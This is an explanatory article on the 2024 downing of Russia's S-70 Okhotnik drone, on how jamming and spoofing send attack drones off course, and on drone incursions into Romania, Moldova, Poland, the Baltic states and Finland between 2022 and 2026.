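People near Kostiantynivka, in the Donetsk region, filmed two white vapour trails. According to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, one trail split, and a new object sped toward the other trail until there was an orange flash. Another video shows the burning drone spiralling down.

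As in Kyiv, the first announcements were wrong. Andriy Kovalenko, head of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, wrote that Ukrainian forces had destroyed a Russian Su-34 bomber, Aeronaut reported. Barič writes in *Aerial War in Ukraine* that Russian channels celebrated the downing of a Ukrainian F-16.

The wreckage fell in a residential area and set a house on fire. Militarnyi's *Downed S-70 Okhotnik UCAV was involved in bombing raids* reports that equipment at the site carried the marking S-70-4, and Ukrainian military intelligence later identified the aircraft as the fourth prototype. Some reports say Russia had built only two or three prototypes, but the marking supports the more common figure of four.

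The fighter's type is less certain. Most reports name an Su-57, and Fighterbomber, a Telegram channel with close ties to Russian aircrews, referred to an Su-57 escort. But Jennings, writing for the defence publisher Janes in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm the type from the video. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Ukrainian News' *The newest russian S-70 Okhotnik aircraft destroyed over Ukraine* said that the pursuer had two engines. The Su-57 has two engines, but so does nearly every other fighter Russia flies.

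### A test, a strike or jamming

Neither government had officially explained the shootdown when the BBC reported it. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian media that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the jet accompanying it had shot it down for safety. But photographs of the wreckage showed the nose of a D-30SN, a glide bomb guided by satellite and inertial navigation. Jennings took the bomb as a sign that the drone was on a combat mission.

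The S-70's flight could have been both a test and a combat mission, since Russia often tests new equipment in combat. The War Zone's *Russia’s S-70 Hunter Drone Was Armed When Shot Down By Friendly Fighter* (2024) gave an operational trial as the most likely explanation. According to the article, Russia was very unlikely to fly an armed drone so close to the border for a trial that did not involve combat. The article also raised the possibility that Russia dropped the bomb on the wreckage afterwards, but found no reports of such a strike.

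Khomenko reports in *Russia’s New D-30SN Glide Bomb Is Powered by US and Asian Tech* that Ukrainian military intelligence later listed the S-70 among the aircraft that can carry this bomb. UNITED24 Media also says that Russia has used S-70s against civilian infrastructure, but a single bomb in the wreckage is not evidence of earlier attacks.

The S-70 probably crossed the front line by accident, whatever its mission was. A strike mission would explain the bomb but not the crossing. Militarnyi gives the bomb's range as 50 to 90 kilometres, so the drone could have hit targets well inside Ukrainian territory from the Russian side. Russia also had little reason to send a crewed fighter over Ukrainian air defences on purpose.

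*Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (Black, Kennedy and Lucas, 2024) called the loss an "unforced error". Analysts told the BBC that Ukraine might have jammed the drone's link, in which case that description would be unfair to Russia. Many jammers operate along the front line, but nobody has published evidence that one affected this aircraft.

Jamming is a less likely explanation if the Su-57 was relaying signals from a ground station to the drone, as the aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi suggested to the BBC it may have been. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 2 kilometres away produces a signal 100 times as strong as an equally powerful one 20 kilometres away. A nearby relay should therefore have been hard to jam, unless the jammer was much more powerful. The fighter got close enough to use a short-range missile, yet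 the drone evidently did not respond. This points to a fault on board, but only if the fighter was carrying a relay.

It is also unclear what the S-70 was supposed to do if it lost its link. In 2021 the test pilot Yevgeny Frolov said that future Okhotniks would be able to return to base after losing contact, according to Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine*. This may mean the existing prototypes could not. If the fourth prototype had no such routine, any break in the link, whether from jamming or a failed radio, could have left it flying west. If it had one, something else must have failed too.

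The website Defence Blog gives a more dramatic account, retold in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims*. Defence Blog cites radio intercepts in which ground commanders told the Su-57 pilot to try to push the drone off course, even with the fighter's wing, before they decided to use a missile. The intercepts do not appear to be public. The account is consistent with the British Ministry of Defence's assessment that Russia had exhausted its attempts to regain control, but that assessment may be based on similar material.

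OECD's *Russian AI-Controlled Stealth Drone Malfunctions and is Destroyed Over Ukraine* (2024), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to an AI malfunction. Nothing published shows that the S-70 was making its own decisions. Russian officials promised to add AI to this type of drone, but a lost control link or a broken autopilot would explain the flight just as well.

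### Did the shootdown protect the technology?

Euromaidan Press' *UK intel* quotes a British assessment that Russia probably destroyed the S-70 to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Where the drone fell therefore mattered much more than it had in Kyiv, where the TB2 came down among Ukrainian firefighters who could collect the pieces. Russia needed the S-70 to fall on the Russian side of the front, much as American commanders had wanted the runaway Reaper to fall inside Afghanistan in 2009.

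Russia shot down its S-70 a minute or two too late for it to crash on the Russian side of the front. Barič puts the crash site about 11 kilometres past the front, and the BBC about 20. The S-70 would cover 11 kilometres in 40 seconds at its claimed top speed of 1,000 kilometres per hour, or 20 kilometres in two minutes at an assumed slower speed of 600 kilometres per hour.

Commanders may have waited in the hope of saving a rare aircraft. The S-70 reportedly cost about $15 million, so a hypothetical 5% chance of regaining control in those two minutes would have been worth about $750,000 to them, or somewhat more given how few prototypes they had. Waiting would also have carried a 95% chance that the wreckage would fall where Ukraine could take it. If secrecy was the main concern, they should have fired before the drone reached the front.

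The delay also endangered the fighter. Fighterbomber complained that both aircraft had flown high over enemy territory, within reach of Ukrainian air defences, and that Russia could have lost the Su-57 as well.

The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) reported on the day of the crash that Ukrainian troops had quickly removed large pieces of the S-70, including much of a wing. Russia then reportedly fired at least one Iskander ballistic missile at the site. According to The Independent, videos suggested that Ukrainian soldiers had already recovered the key components.

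Ukraine has published little about what it learned. Its military intelligence service listed 30 foreign components, including chips from Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Infineon, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine*. The list helps officials trace how Russia gets around sanctions, but contains little about how to detect or fight the aircraft.

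Khrapchynskyi judged from photographs of the crash site that the round engine nozzle and the many rivets would make the drone easier to see on radar. Russia had already shown this nozzle in public and had unveiled a stealthier one in 2021. The drone's coating, sensors and radio equipment would be more valuable than the nozzle to Ukraine and its allies, who have not said publicly what they found.

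The shootdown therefore failed to prevent capture, but it may have limited what Ukraine gained from the wreck. The RQ-170 that came down in Iran in 2011 was nearly whole, and Iran used it to build copies. An S-70 that landed intact would have given Ukraine working equipment, and perhaps the software and codes for the control link. The missile hit, the fall from high altitude and the fire must have destroyed some of that.

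How much Russia gained by shooting down the drone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ukrainian air defences might have shot it down a few minutes later, leaving much the same wreckage. But as far as anyone has reported, they had not fired on either aircraft by then, and the Ukrainian officer said the drone's tanks were full. The drone had a bomb on board and a claimed range of 6,000 kilometres, so it could have crossed Ukraine and reached Poland, about 1,000 kilometres to the west.

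Russia has continued to test the S-70. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's $15 million stealth drone is back* reports that analysts at AviVector found one in satellite images of Russia's main flight test centre on three dates in 2025. The article says the cause of the 2024 loss is still a closely held secret in Moscow, and concludes that Russia now keeps the drone away from Ukraine. That is plausible, but pictures of an aircraft parked at its home base cannot show where it has flown. In July 2026, Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik* reported that series production, which Russia had forecast for 2024, had still not visibly begun.

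## How jamming and spoofing send attack drones off course

When the S-70 strayed over Ukraine in 2024, a Russian fighter was close enough to shoot it down. A one-way attack drone flies alone, and usually no operator is connected to it. Russia and Ukraine launch these drones in large numbers at targets hundreds of kilometres away. Both also use electronic warfare, including jamming and spoofing, to disrupt the navigation of incoming drones. Some of the drones end up in countries that are not fighting.

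### How the drones navigate

The best-documented type is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets* explains that the drone carries its target's coordinates and gets its own position from satellites, and the autopilot works out a course between the two. Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026) compares most Gerans to slow cruise missiles that fly to stored coordinates without human control. Such a drone has no control link, so nobody can recall it or correct its route after takeoff, and it has no lost-link routine.

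Some Gerans, however, can be controlled in flight. Odessa Journal describes recent ones with 4G modems that allow route changes over mobile phone networks. Ukrainska Pravda reports in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026) that Ukrainian military intelligence examined another with a camera and a radio modem, which an operator could use to fly it manually.

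When a drone loses satellite signals, it falls back on inertial sensors, which are usually cheap. The Geran that Ukrainian intelligence examined used a Japanese sensor module designed for cars.

### Jamming and drift

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are weak by the time they arrive, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) points out. A jammer on the ground is far closer to the drone and can easily overpower these signals.

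The inertial system then adds up its acceleration readings once to get speed and again to get distance. Suppose an accelerometer is wrong by a constant one thousandth of g, the acceleration due to gravity, and nothing corrects it. After ten minutes the position error is

½ × 0.00981 × 600² ≈ 1,770 metres

or about 1.8 kilometres. Early in the flight, this error roughly quadruples each time the duration doubles. Rotation sensors cause further trouble. As they drift, the system misjudges which way is down and mistakes part of gravity for acceleration. A drift of one degree an hour adds about 1.7 kilometres after ten minutes, and cheap sensors can drift much faster than that.

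Purely inertial navigation with such sensors would be useless over several hours. Militarnyi describes a simpler fallback, in which the drone holds its last direction with a compass and its last altitude with a barometer until the satellite signals return. The sideways error then depends mainly on the heading. If the heading is wrong by 5 degrees for 500 kilometres, the drone ends up

500 × sin 5° ≈ 44 kilometres

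to one side. Wind can push it farther, because a compass shows where the drone is pointing, not where it is going. At an assumed 180 kilometres per hour, the flight takes nearly three hours. A steady crosswind of 36 kilometres per hour would carry the drone about 100 kilometres sideways in that time, unless the autopilot allowed for it.

These are pessimistic cases. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* gives a typical drift of about 2 kilometres for every 100 flown without satellite navigation, equivalent to a heading error of just over one degree. At that rate, a drone would drift about 10 kilometres over a 500-kilometre flight.

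The route determines whether an error of this size matters. Ust-Luga, a Russian port on the Gulf of Finland that Ukraine has attacked, is only about 30 kilometres from Estonia. A Ukrainian drone that loses its satellite signals on the way there and keeps its heading may also overshoot the port, cross the gulf and reach Finland roughly 100 kilometres later.

When the signals return, the drone recalculates its course from its true position. Jamming over a small area should therefore cause only a temporary detour. If a drone ends up far from its route, usually either the jamming lasted for much of the remaining flight or something else went wrong.

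### Wide-area spoofing

The spoofing that Iran said it used on the RQ-170 would have required precise knowledge of the aircraft's position, but wide-area spoofing does not. A transmitter broadcasts false signals that are stronger than the real ones, and every receiver that accepts them computes a false position. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues note in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) that spoofed equipment still appears to work, whereas a jammed receiver stops giving a position.

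False signals may shift every position a drone calculates by a set distance, which makes the drone miss its target by the same distance in the opposite direction.

The signals may instead give every receiver nearly the same position. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the positions that ships broadcast. They counted a suspicious jump only if at least two ships that had been within about 10 kilometres of each other suddenly reported positions within about 10 metres of each other. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they found many such jumps around Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and around St Petersburg.

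A false position of this kind could turn a drone sharply. For example, a drone might be flying north over Russia, just east of Latvia, toward the port of Ust-Luga. If false signals place it in St Petersburg, the port appears to lie to the west-south-west, and the autopilot turns toward Latvia or Estonia. If they place it in Kaliningrad, the port appears to lie to the north-east, and the drone flies deeper into Russia. The calculated position hardly changes, so the drone keeps the same course until it leaves the affected area or runs out of fuel.

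This example is simplified, and good software would detect that a drone with plenty of airspeed appeared to be stationary. However, Winkel and colleagues found that false positions often moved in smooth circles, possibly to resemble a ship's movements. Earlier jamming would also make a false position harder to reject, because software cannot safely rule out a satellite position 40 kilometres from the drone's own estimate if that estimate could be wrong by 44 kilometres.

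Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*, says spoofing often just sends incorrect timing information, which confuses the receiver without steering the drone anywhere in particular.

From the ground, a diverted drone can look much like one with a fault or a badly planned route:

| Cause | Likely track | What else could produce it |
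|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Straight, but drifting off the route | A faulty compass or satellite receiver |
| Spoofing | A turn, then a steady new course | A planned waypoint |
| Damage | A circle, a curve or an early descent | Spoofing, or a planned manoeuvre |
| Wrong stored coordinates | A normal flight to the wrong place | A deliberate flight |

A small mistake in the coordinates is enough to send a drone off course. At the latitude of Latvia, entering a longitude one degree too low moves a waypoint about 62 kilometres west.

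### Russian drones in Belarus

Ukraine has spoofed Russian drones on a large scale. Kyiv Post reports that Ihnat, the air force spokesman, confirmed the use of a system called Pokrova, which replaces satellite signals so that drones miss their targets or crash. Litnarovych cites a November 2024 Le Monde report that Ukraine was turning Shaheds back toward Russia and Belarus (*Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology*).

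The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, counted nine Russian drones entering Belarus in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November (quoted in Vakulina, 2024, *Lost and spoofed*). Ukraine said Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones that November, so at most about 6% of them ended up in Belarus.

Ukraine began deploying another jamming and spoofing system, Lima, in the same month that the regular drone flights into Belarus began. The timing fits the theory that electronic warfare caused these flights, but Russia was also launching more drones, so some of the increase in flights would have happened anyway.

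John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, suggested to Vakulina that the drones go to Belarus instead of back to Russia because spoofers turn them gradually. Geography may matter as much, since Kyiv is only about 90 kilometres from Belarus and a drone approaching from the north-east doesn't need to turn far to reach it.

Ukraine publishes a count of drones that it neither shot down nor saw reach a target. On one night at the start of December 2024, the count was 50 of the 110 drones that Russia launched. The count is a poor measure of spoofing because some of the 110 were decoys, which may simply have flown until they crashed.

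Lima's manufacturer, Cascade Systems, claims to have jammed more than 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months, but a jammed drone may recover its position and continue to its target. Maksym Skoretsky, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, said in Kyiv Post that jammed weapons "still fall and hit something". An intact drone with its warhead can do more damage than the debris from one shot down, so electronic warfare can shift the danger to people elsewhere.

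### Interference over the Baltic

Interference around the Baltic has grown. A monitoring station run by a Polish state institute in Gdańsk recorded major disruption on 63% of days in early August 2026, and the institute described a drastic increase in deliberate interference since the start of the year (Parsonson, 2026, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast*).

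In May, Darius Kuliesius, a Lithuanian regulator, said that Russia had increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports his estimate that they have a range of up to 450 kilometres. Russia has often denied such accusations.

nra.lv's *Krievija var viltot GPS signālus dziļāk Eiropā, nekā domāts* adds that the regulator estimated the range from disturbances in the positions that aircraft broadcast. Altitude makes a large difference here, because satellite-navigation frequencies travel in nearly straight lines. By the line-of-sight formula used earlier for the Global Hawk, a ground transmitter can reach an airliner at 11,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, close to the Lithuanian figure. It can reach a drone at 1,000 metres from only about 130 kilometres.

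Kaliningrad is more than 700 kilometres from Ust-Luga, so if spoofing diverts drones near the Gulf of Finland, the transmitters are probably much closer to them. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones*, citing The Telegraph, reports that interference from Kaliningrad sends drones toward Finland and the Baltic states. This popular explanation could work for drones near Lithuania, but the distance makes it doubtful for those near the Gulf of Finland.

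Winkel and colleagues found that ships north-east of Estonia have also reported false positions around Kaliningrad. These ships were well beyond the normal range of a transmitter there, so a false signal does not necessarily come from the place it indicates. The researchers warn that ship data alone cannot establish who is responsible. Some of the jumps in reported position, including those near Stockholm and Amsterdam, may be data errors.

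Even strong interference can be hard to trace. Two large waves of interference hit northern Europe in November 2026. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracker. Some interference comes from space. *Chasing Lightning* (2026) identified powerful bursts on 75 days, usually strongest in the Baltic region. A short burst should do little harm to a drone, because the drone can correct its course afterwards.

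### Countermeasures

The main protection against jamming is an antenna with several elements. A jamming signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and the receiver uses these differences to find the signal's direction and cancel it. An antenna with 16 elements can block up to 15 jamming sources, according to Nordsint. Shahed antennas had four elements early in the war and later eight, 12 and 16.

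Militarnyi says such antennas can weaken the signals from several jammers by 50 decibels, a factor of 100,000 in power. A jammer would then have to be about 316 times closer (the square root of 100,000) to have the same effect, so one that worked from 30 kilometres against an ordinary antenna would have to be within 100 metres. Defenders therefore use more jammers than the antenna can block, or aim very powerful ones directly at the drone.

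The antennas are less reliable against spoofing. Hardie told Vakulina that Russia's Kometa receiver can detect attempted jamming but that spoofing is more subtle. A false signal only slightly stronger than the real one may not look like interference.

Cost also limits their use. Nordsint's reporters, posing as Russian military buyers, were quoted about $8,000 for an eight-element antenna and $16,000 for a 16-element one.

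A camera can help a drone navigate without radio signals by comparing the ground with stored images. Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance* describes a module that does this to refine the drone's aim or recognise objects. Navigating a whole route this way is harder because the drone would need images of recognisable places along it. Open water and unbroken forest have few landmarks, and fog can hide them. A camera would be most useful for occasionally correcting accumulated drift.

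Ukraine may need such methods more than Russia does. Militarnyi expects Russia to eventually cover its whole territory with electronic warfare, which would make satellite navigation useless for Ukrainian drones attacking Russia.

### Telling a stray drone from one sent on purpose

After a drone crashes in a third country, investigators can usually learn more about what it was than about where it was going. Wreckage shows the type of drone and whether it carried a warhead. Labels can help trace the parts. Nordsint found antennas from Russian drones marked in Chinese as farm equipment, some with the letters ALB, which may stand for the Alabuga drone factory.

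A drone carrying a warhead may not have been aimed at the place where it fell. In September 2026, NATO jets shot down an armed Russian Gerbera, a simplified version of the Geran, over Lithuania. The Lithuanian president said the preliminary finding was that the drone had been meant for Ukraine and that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted it (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026).

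The antenna and modem are more useful evidence. A simple antenna makes accidental diversion more plausible, and a working modem means someone might have changed the route after launch. A SIM card from the country where the drone crashed would suggest that someone expected it to fly there, or at least close enough to the border to pick up that country's phone signal.

If radar detected a drone, its flight track can show where it turned. Investigators can then check whether nearby ships and aircraft had navigation trouble at the same time. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) explains that spoofing distorts ships' tracks, while jamming often leaves gaps in them. Poor radio reception can also cause gaps.

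*French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) reports that Latvia said it had identified Russian electronic warfare before a drone entered from Russia in June 2026. That supports Latvia's explanation, but interference is common in the region. If it occurs on 63% of days, as in Gdańsk, finding it on the day of an incursion raises the odds that it caused the incursion by a factor of at most 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.63). Interference at the place and minute the drone turned would be much stronger evidence.

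A shared cause is also more likely when several drones stray together. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on one night in November 2026. If Ukraine had launched 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of straying because of its own fault (both figures are invented), the chance of four or more doing so would be about 2%. Interference is a more likely explanation than separate faults, although a planner could also have loaded the same wrong waypoint into several drones.

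The best evidence of intent is the route stored on the drone's memory chip, if the chip survives and investigators can read it. A route that ends in Ukraine would suggest that a Russian drone found in Lithuania had strayed. Investigators could also use the route to test the claim by Russia's foreign intelligence service, reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026), that Ukraine intends to attack Russia from Latvia. But the chip might hold an old route, or one that an operator later changed by modem.

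The flight log of a gradually spoofed drone, if there is one, might show a normal flight along its route, because the drone would have recorded the false positions. A radar track showing the drone somewhere else at the same time would then be direct evidence of spoofing.

The country that launched the drone knows its planned route. After a drone crashed in Lithuania in October 2026, Ukraine said that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted it and offered to share information with Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). A government has an interest in blaming its enemy, so Lithuania should compare Ukraine's information with its own radar data and any evidence left in the wreckage.

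Proof that Russia diverted a drone would not show that it meant the drone to enter a NATO country. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, has claimed that Russia did intend this, citing intelligence that it had redirected drones on purpose to stir up tension (Kyiv Independent, *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says*, 2026). In May he said Russia was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". An ordinary air defence would also try to do that. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia was rerouting drones toward Europe, but it came from one side and without published data.

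Kuliesius told Reuters that interference from Kaliningrad rises during Ukrainian drone attacks. This is consistent with both self-defence and a plan to send the drones abroad. Recordings of the false signals would help distinguish the two. Signals that repeatedly turned drones west, when other false positions would have protected the targets equally well, would be good evidence of a plan.

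## Drones from the war in Ukraine that strayed into other countries, 2022 to 2026

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, drones from the war have entered at least nine other countries. Most flew out again or came down on empty ground, but in May 2026 one hit an apartment block in Romania and injured two people. Officials can usually identify whose drone it was, but they have much more trouble working out why it came. An incursion is any unauthorised entry into a country's airspace. A drone is a stray only if nobody meant it to go there, so fewer of the flights are known to be strays than are known to be incursions.

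### The early cases

In March 2022 a Tu-141, a Soviet-era jet reconnaissance drone, crashed in Zagreb, Croatia, about 550 kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian territory. The reason it flew there remains unclear, so it is not a confirmed stray.

From 2023, the usual incident was an attack drone crashing in Romania. Russia was attacking Ukrainian ports on the Danube, which forms part of Ukraine's border with Romania, and some of its drones crashed on the Romanian side, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. Romania mostly responded by sending up jets, collecting debris, building shelters near the border and protesting to Moscow, according to ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026). It avoided shooting at the drones because it did not want to escalate the conflict or look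 like a party to the war, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Romania Invests Heavily in Air Defense to Counter Russian Threat*.

Moldova, which lies between Ukraine and Romania, recorded four incidents in 2022, six in 2023 and ten in 2024, some involving missiles. Drones and missiles also strayed into Poland, and in September 2024 an armed Russian Shahed crashed in eastern Latvia. NATO fighters first shot down one of the war's drones over allied territory in September 2025.

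### Poland in September 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, 19 to 21 Russian drones flew into Poland, according to published counts. *Russian Drone Incursions in Poland and Romania* (Starinac and Bostenaru, 2025) describes this as the largest breach of Polish airspace since the invasion began. Allied jets shot down four of the drones. IntelliNews' *Eastern flank drone incidents test Nato's defences* (2026) reports that the drones flew halfway across the country.

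One drone came down in a field in the village of Czosnówka. A photograph in *Can NATO stop Russian drone incursions?* (Gaál, 2025) shows it damaged but in one piece, so it had not exploded. Debris damaged a house and a car in another village, Wyryki.

Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets a member call for consultations among the allies, and NATO started Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its air defences in the east. Skujins (2026), in *Explained*, reports that President Trump initially suggested the incursion was an accident, and that Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied, "No, that wasn't a mistake." Russia and Belarus denied that it was intentional.

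The number of drones makes separate faults very unlikely, but jamming or spoofing could have diverted the whole group. The distance they flew is also inconclusive, because although ordinary drift would not carry a drone to the middle of Poland, one that missed its target and kept its heading could get there. Stored routes ending in Poland would be much better evidence that Russia sent them there deliberately.

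Four days later a Russian drone entered Romania. Fighter jets followed it for 50 minutes until it left, according to the Romanian foreign minister, quoted in Novyny.LIVE's *Russia tests Europe's response to drone attacks*. In May of that year Romania had passed a law allowing its forces to shoot down drones in peacetime, but the pilots did not shoot this one down.

In November 2025 a drone flew deeper into Romania than any before it, and Romanian F-16s and German Eurofighters took off in response, according to JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026). On 25 November drones crossed into Romania and Moldova, and one landed on the roof of a house in the Moldovan village of Cuhureștii de Jos.

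### The Baltic states and Finland in 2026

In 2026 Ukraine increased its long-range attacks on Russia, including on targets near the Baltic Sea, and several of its drones strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare.

The political damage was greatest in Latvia, where stray Ukrainian drones crashed at an empty oil depot in May and the crash led to the fall of the government. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO's Baltic patrol shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, the first a NATO jet had shot down there.

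That month a drone near Lithuania's border with Belarus also brought Vilnius to a standstill. The authorities texted people to take shelter, closed the airport and moved the president and prime minister to underground bunkers. Skujins calls it the first drone incursion that sent civilians in the European Union to shelters. The published accounts do not establish whose drone it was, so it is not a confirmed stray.

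On 8 June a French Rafale fighter shot down a drone near Berzgale, a Latvian village about 30 kilometres from the Russian border. Nobody was hurt. Sytas and Laizans reported that the Latvian army said the drone had entered from Russia "as a result of Russian electromagnetic warfare" but did not say whose it was. Sytas and Laizans later described it as a stray Ukrainian drone.

People found pieces of another Ukrainian drone in a field in Moldova the same day. It may have been the drone that IntelliNews reports was carrying explosives and blew up overnight at Lopatna, 50 kilometres from the Moldovan capital. Moldova blamed Russia for the incident because Russia was waging the war.

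NATO shot down another Ukrainian drone over the Balvi area of Latvia on 14 August. The Latvian armed forces identified it as Ukrainian six days later, after examining the debris, but would not name the model because that might reveal details of Ukraine's operations. Officials believed it had come in from Belarus.

A drone that crosses from Russia or Belarus can easily be Ukrainian, because Ukraine's drones fly over Russia to reach their targets. This possibility applies to the armed drone that entered Lithuania from Belarus shortly after midnight on 15 September. An Italian NATO jet shot it down near the village of Pratkūnai, not far from Kaunas, the country's second city. Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, said the same day that the drone "most probably came from Russia" (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*).

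Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said the drone carried an explosive but wanted experts to examine the debris before identifying whose drone it was. It turned out to be a Russian Gerbera, and Lithuania's preliminary finding was that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted it. So Ukraine's jamming has probably sent drones into the Baltic states too.

The incursions continued through the autumn:

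- In October a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, and Ukraine apologised.
- In November, NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons were moving from Belarus toward the border.
- Early on 27 November a drone briefly crossed into eastern Latvia. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site. The military identified neither the intruder's origin nor its fate.

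### Romania and its neighbours in 2026

The drones over Romania were mostly Russian, and some caused damage. On 25 April a Geran-2 carrying explosives flew 15 kilometres through Romanian airspace at low altitude and crashed on the edge of Galați, a city on the Danube, damaging an outbuilding and a power pole. Video published by ABC News shows emergency workers destroying the remains in a controlled explosion.

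On 29 May another Geran-2 hit the top floor of an apartment block in Galați and set the roof on fire, injuring a mother and child. The foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, confirmed that the drone was Russian and carried explosives. No earlier strike in this war had hit a densely populated area of a NATO country and caused injuries. The Kyiv Independent article opens with a reference to civilians killed by drones in Romania, but its account of this strike lists two people injured. Romanian authorities said they had too little time to intercept the drone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Wake-Up Call on the Danube*.

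Eight weeks later Romania shot down a drone for the first time. Radar picked it up at 9:30 a.m. on 24 July, about 20 kilometres off the Black Sea coast, and two Romanian F-16s and two Italian Eurofighters took off. One of the F-16s shot it down at about 11 a.m. near Padina, in eastern Romania. The Jerusalem Post's *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time* reports that the pieces fell in a wheat field and harmed nobody. President Nicușor Dan said the area was uninhabited, "so the pilot was able to shoot without any risk".

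Padina is about 220 kilometres from where radar first detected the drone. To cover that distance in 90 minutes, the drone would have had to average just under 150 kilometres per hour, which is plausible for a Shahed, the type the pilots thought they saw.

Romanian F-16s shot down two more drones on the following two days. Romania expelled a Russian diplomat, recalled its ambassador from Moscow and handed the Russian ambassador pieces of a drone. Țoiu said the fragments proved "their Russian origin beyond any doubt". The Russian embassy replied that Russia "has never directed and does not direct combat drones" to Romanian territory. Both statements can be true, because wreckage can show who built a drone without showing where its operators meant it to go.

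Romania and Bulgaria had several more incursions by aerial drones in August, including these four:

- On 8 August a drone flew about 100 metres into Bulgaria from Romania and exploded near an international gas pipeline. Romanian radar had not seen it. Ukraine denied targeting Bulgaria, according to CBS News' *NATO fighter jet shoots down drone in Romania near border with Ukraine*.
- In mid-August a drone crashed in a Romanian wood without causing any known damage, as reported in Euronews' *Drone crashes in Romania after flying undetected at 'very low altitude'* (2026).
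- On 16 August a Spanish F-18 shot down a drone that had entered Romania from Moldova. A NATO spokesman said it "appears to be Russian", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*.
- On 20 August a drone entered near Galați and crashed on unpopulated land near Grindu, with no casualties, according to Popescu (2026), in *Another drone enters Romanian airspace, crashes in Tulcea County*.

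The cause of the Bulgarian incident is unknown, and published reports do not establish what caused the two crashes in Romania, so none of the three should count as a proven stray.

One night in late November, the Polish military authorised its forces to shoot down a Russian drone, but they held fire when the drone turned east, according to Vivdych's *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (2026).

### Official counts

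Moldova's and Romania's defence ministries have published the most useful totals:

| Country | 2022 to 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova | 20 | 17 | 44 by 24 September |
| Romania | About 5 | 9 | 30 by 27 September |

The Moldovan figures come from Pro TV's *De la 4 la 44 de incidente în 5 ani* (2026). The Romanian figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *Więcej chęci niż środków. Rumunia wobec zagrożenia dronowego* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

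The figure of about five for Romania from 2022 to 2024 comes from subtracting the 2025 and 2026 counts from the total. The ministry had counted 33 violations since 2022 by late July 2026, according to BlackSeaNews' *У Румунії підрахували, скільки разів російські дрони порушували її повітряний простір*. ABC News gives at least 19 of them for 2026, and OSW gives nine for 2025.

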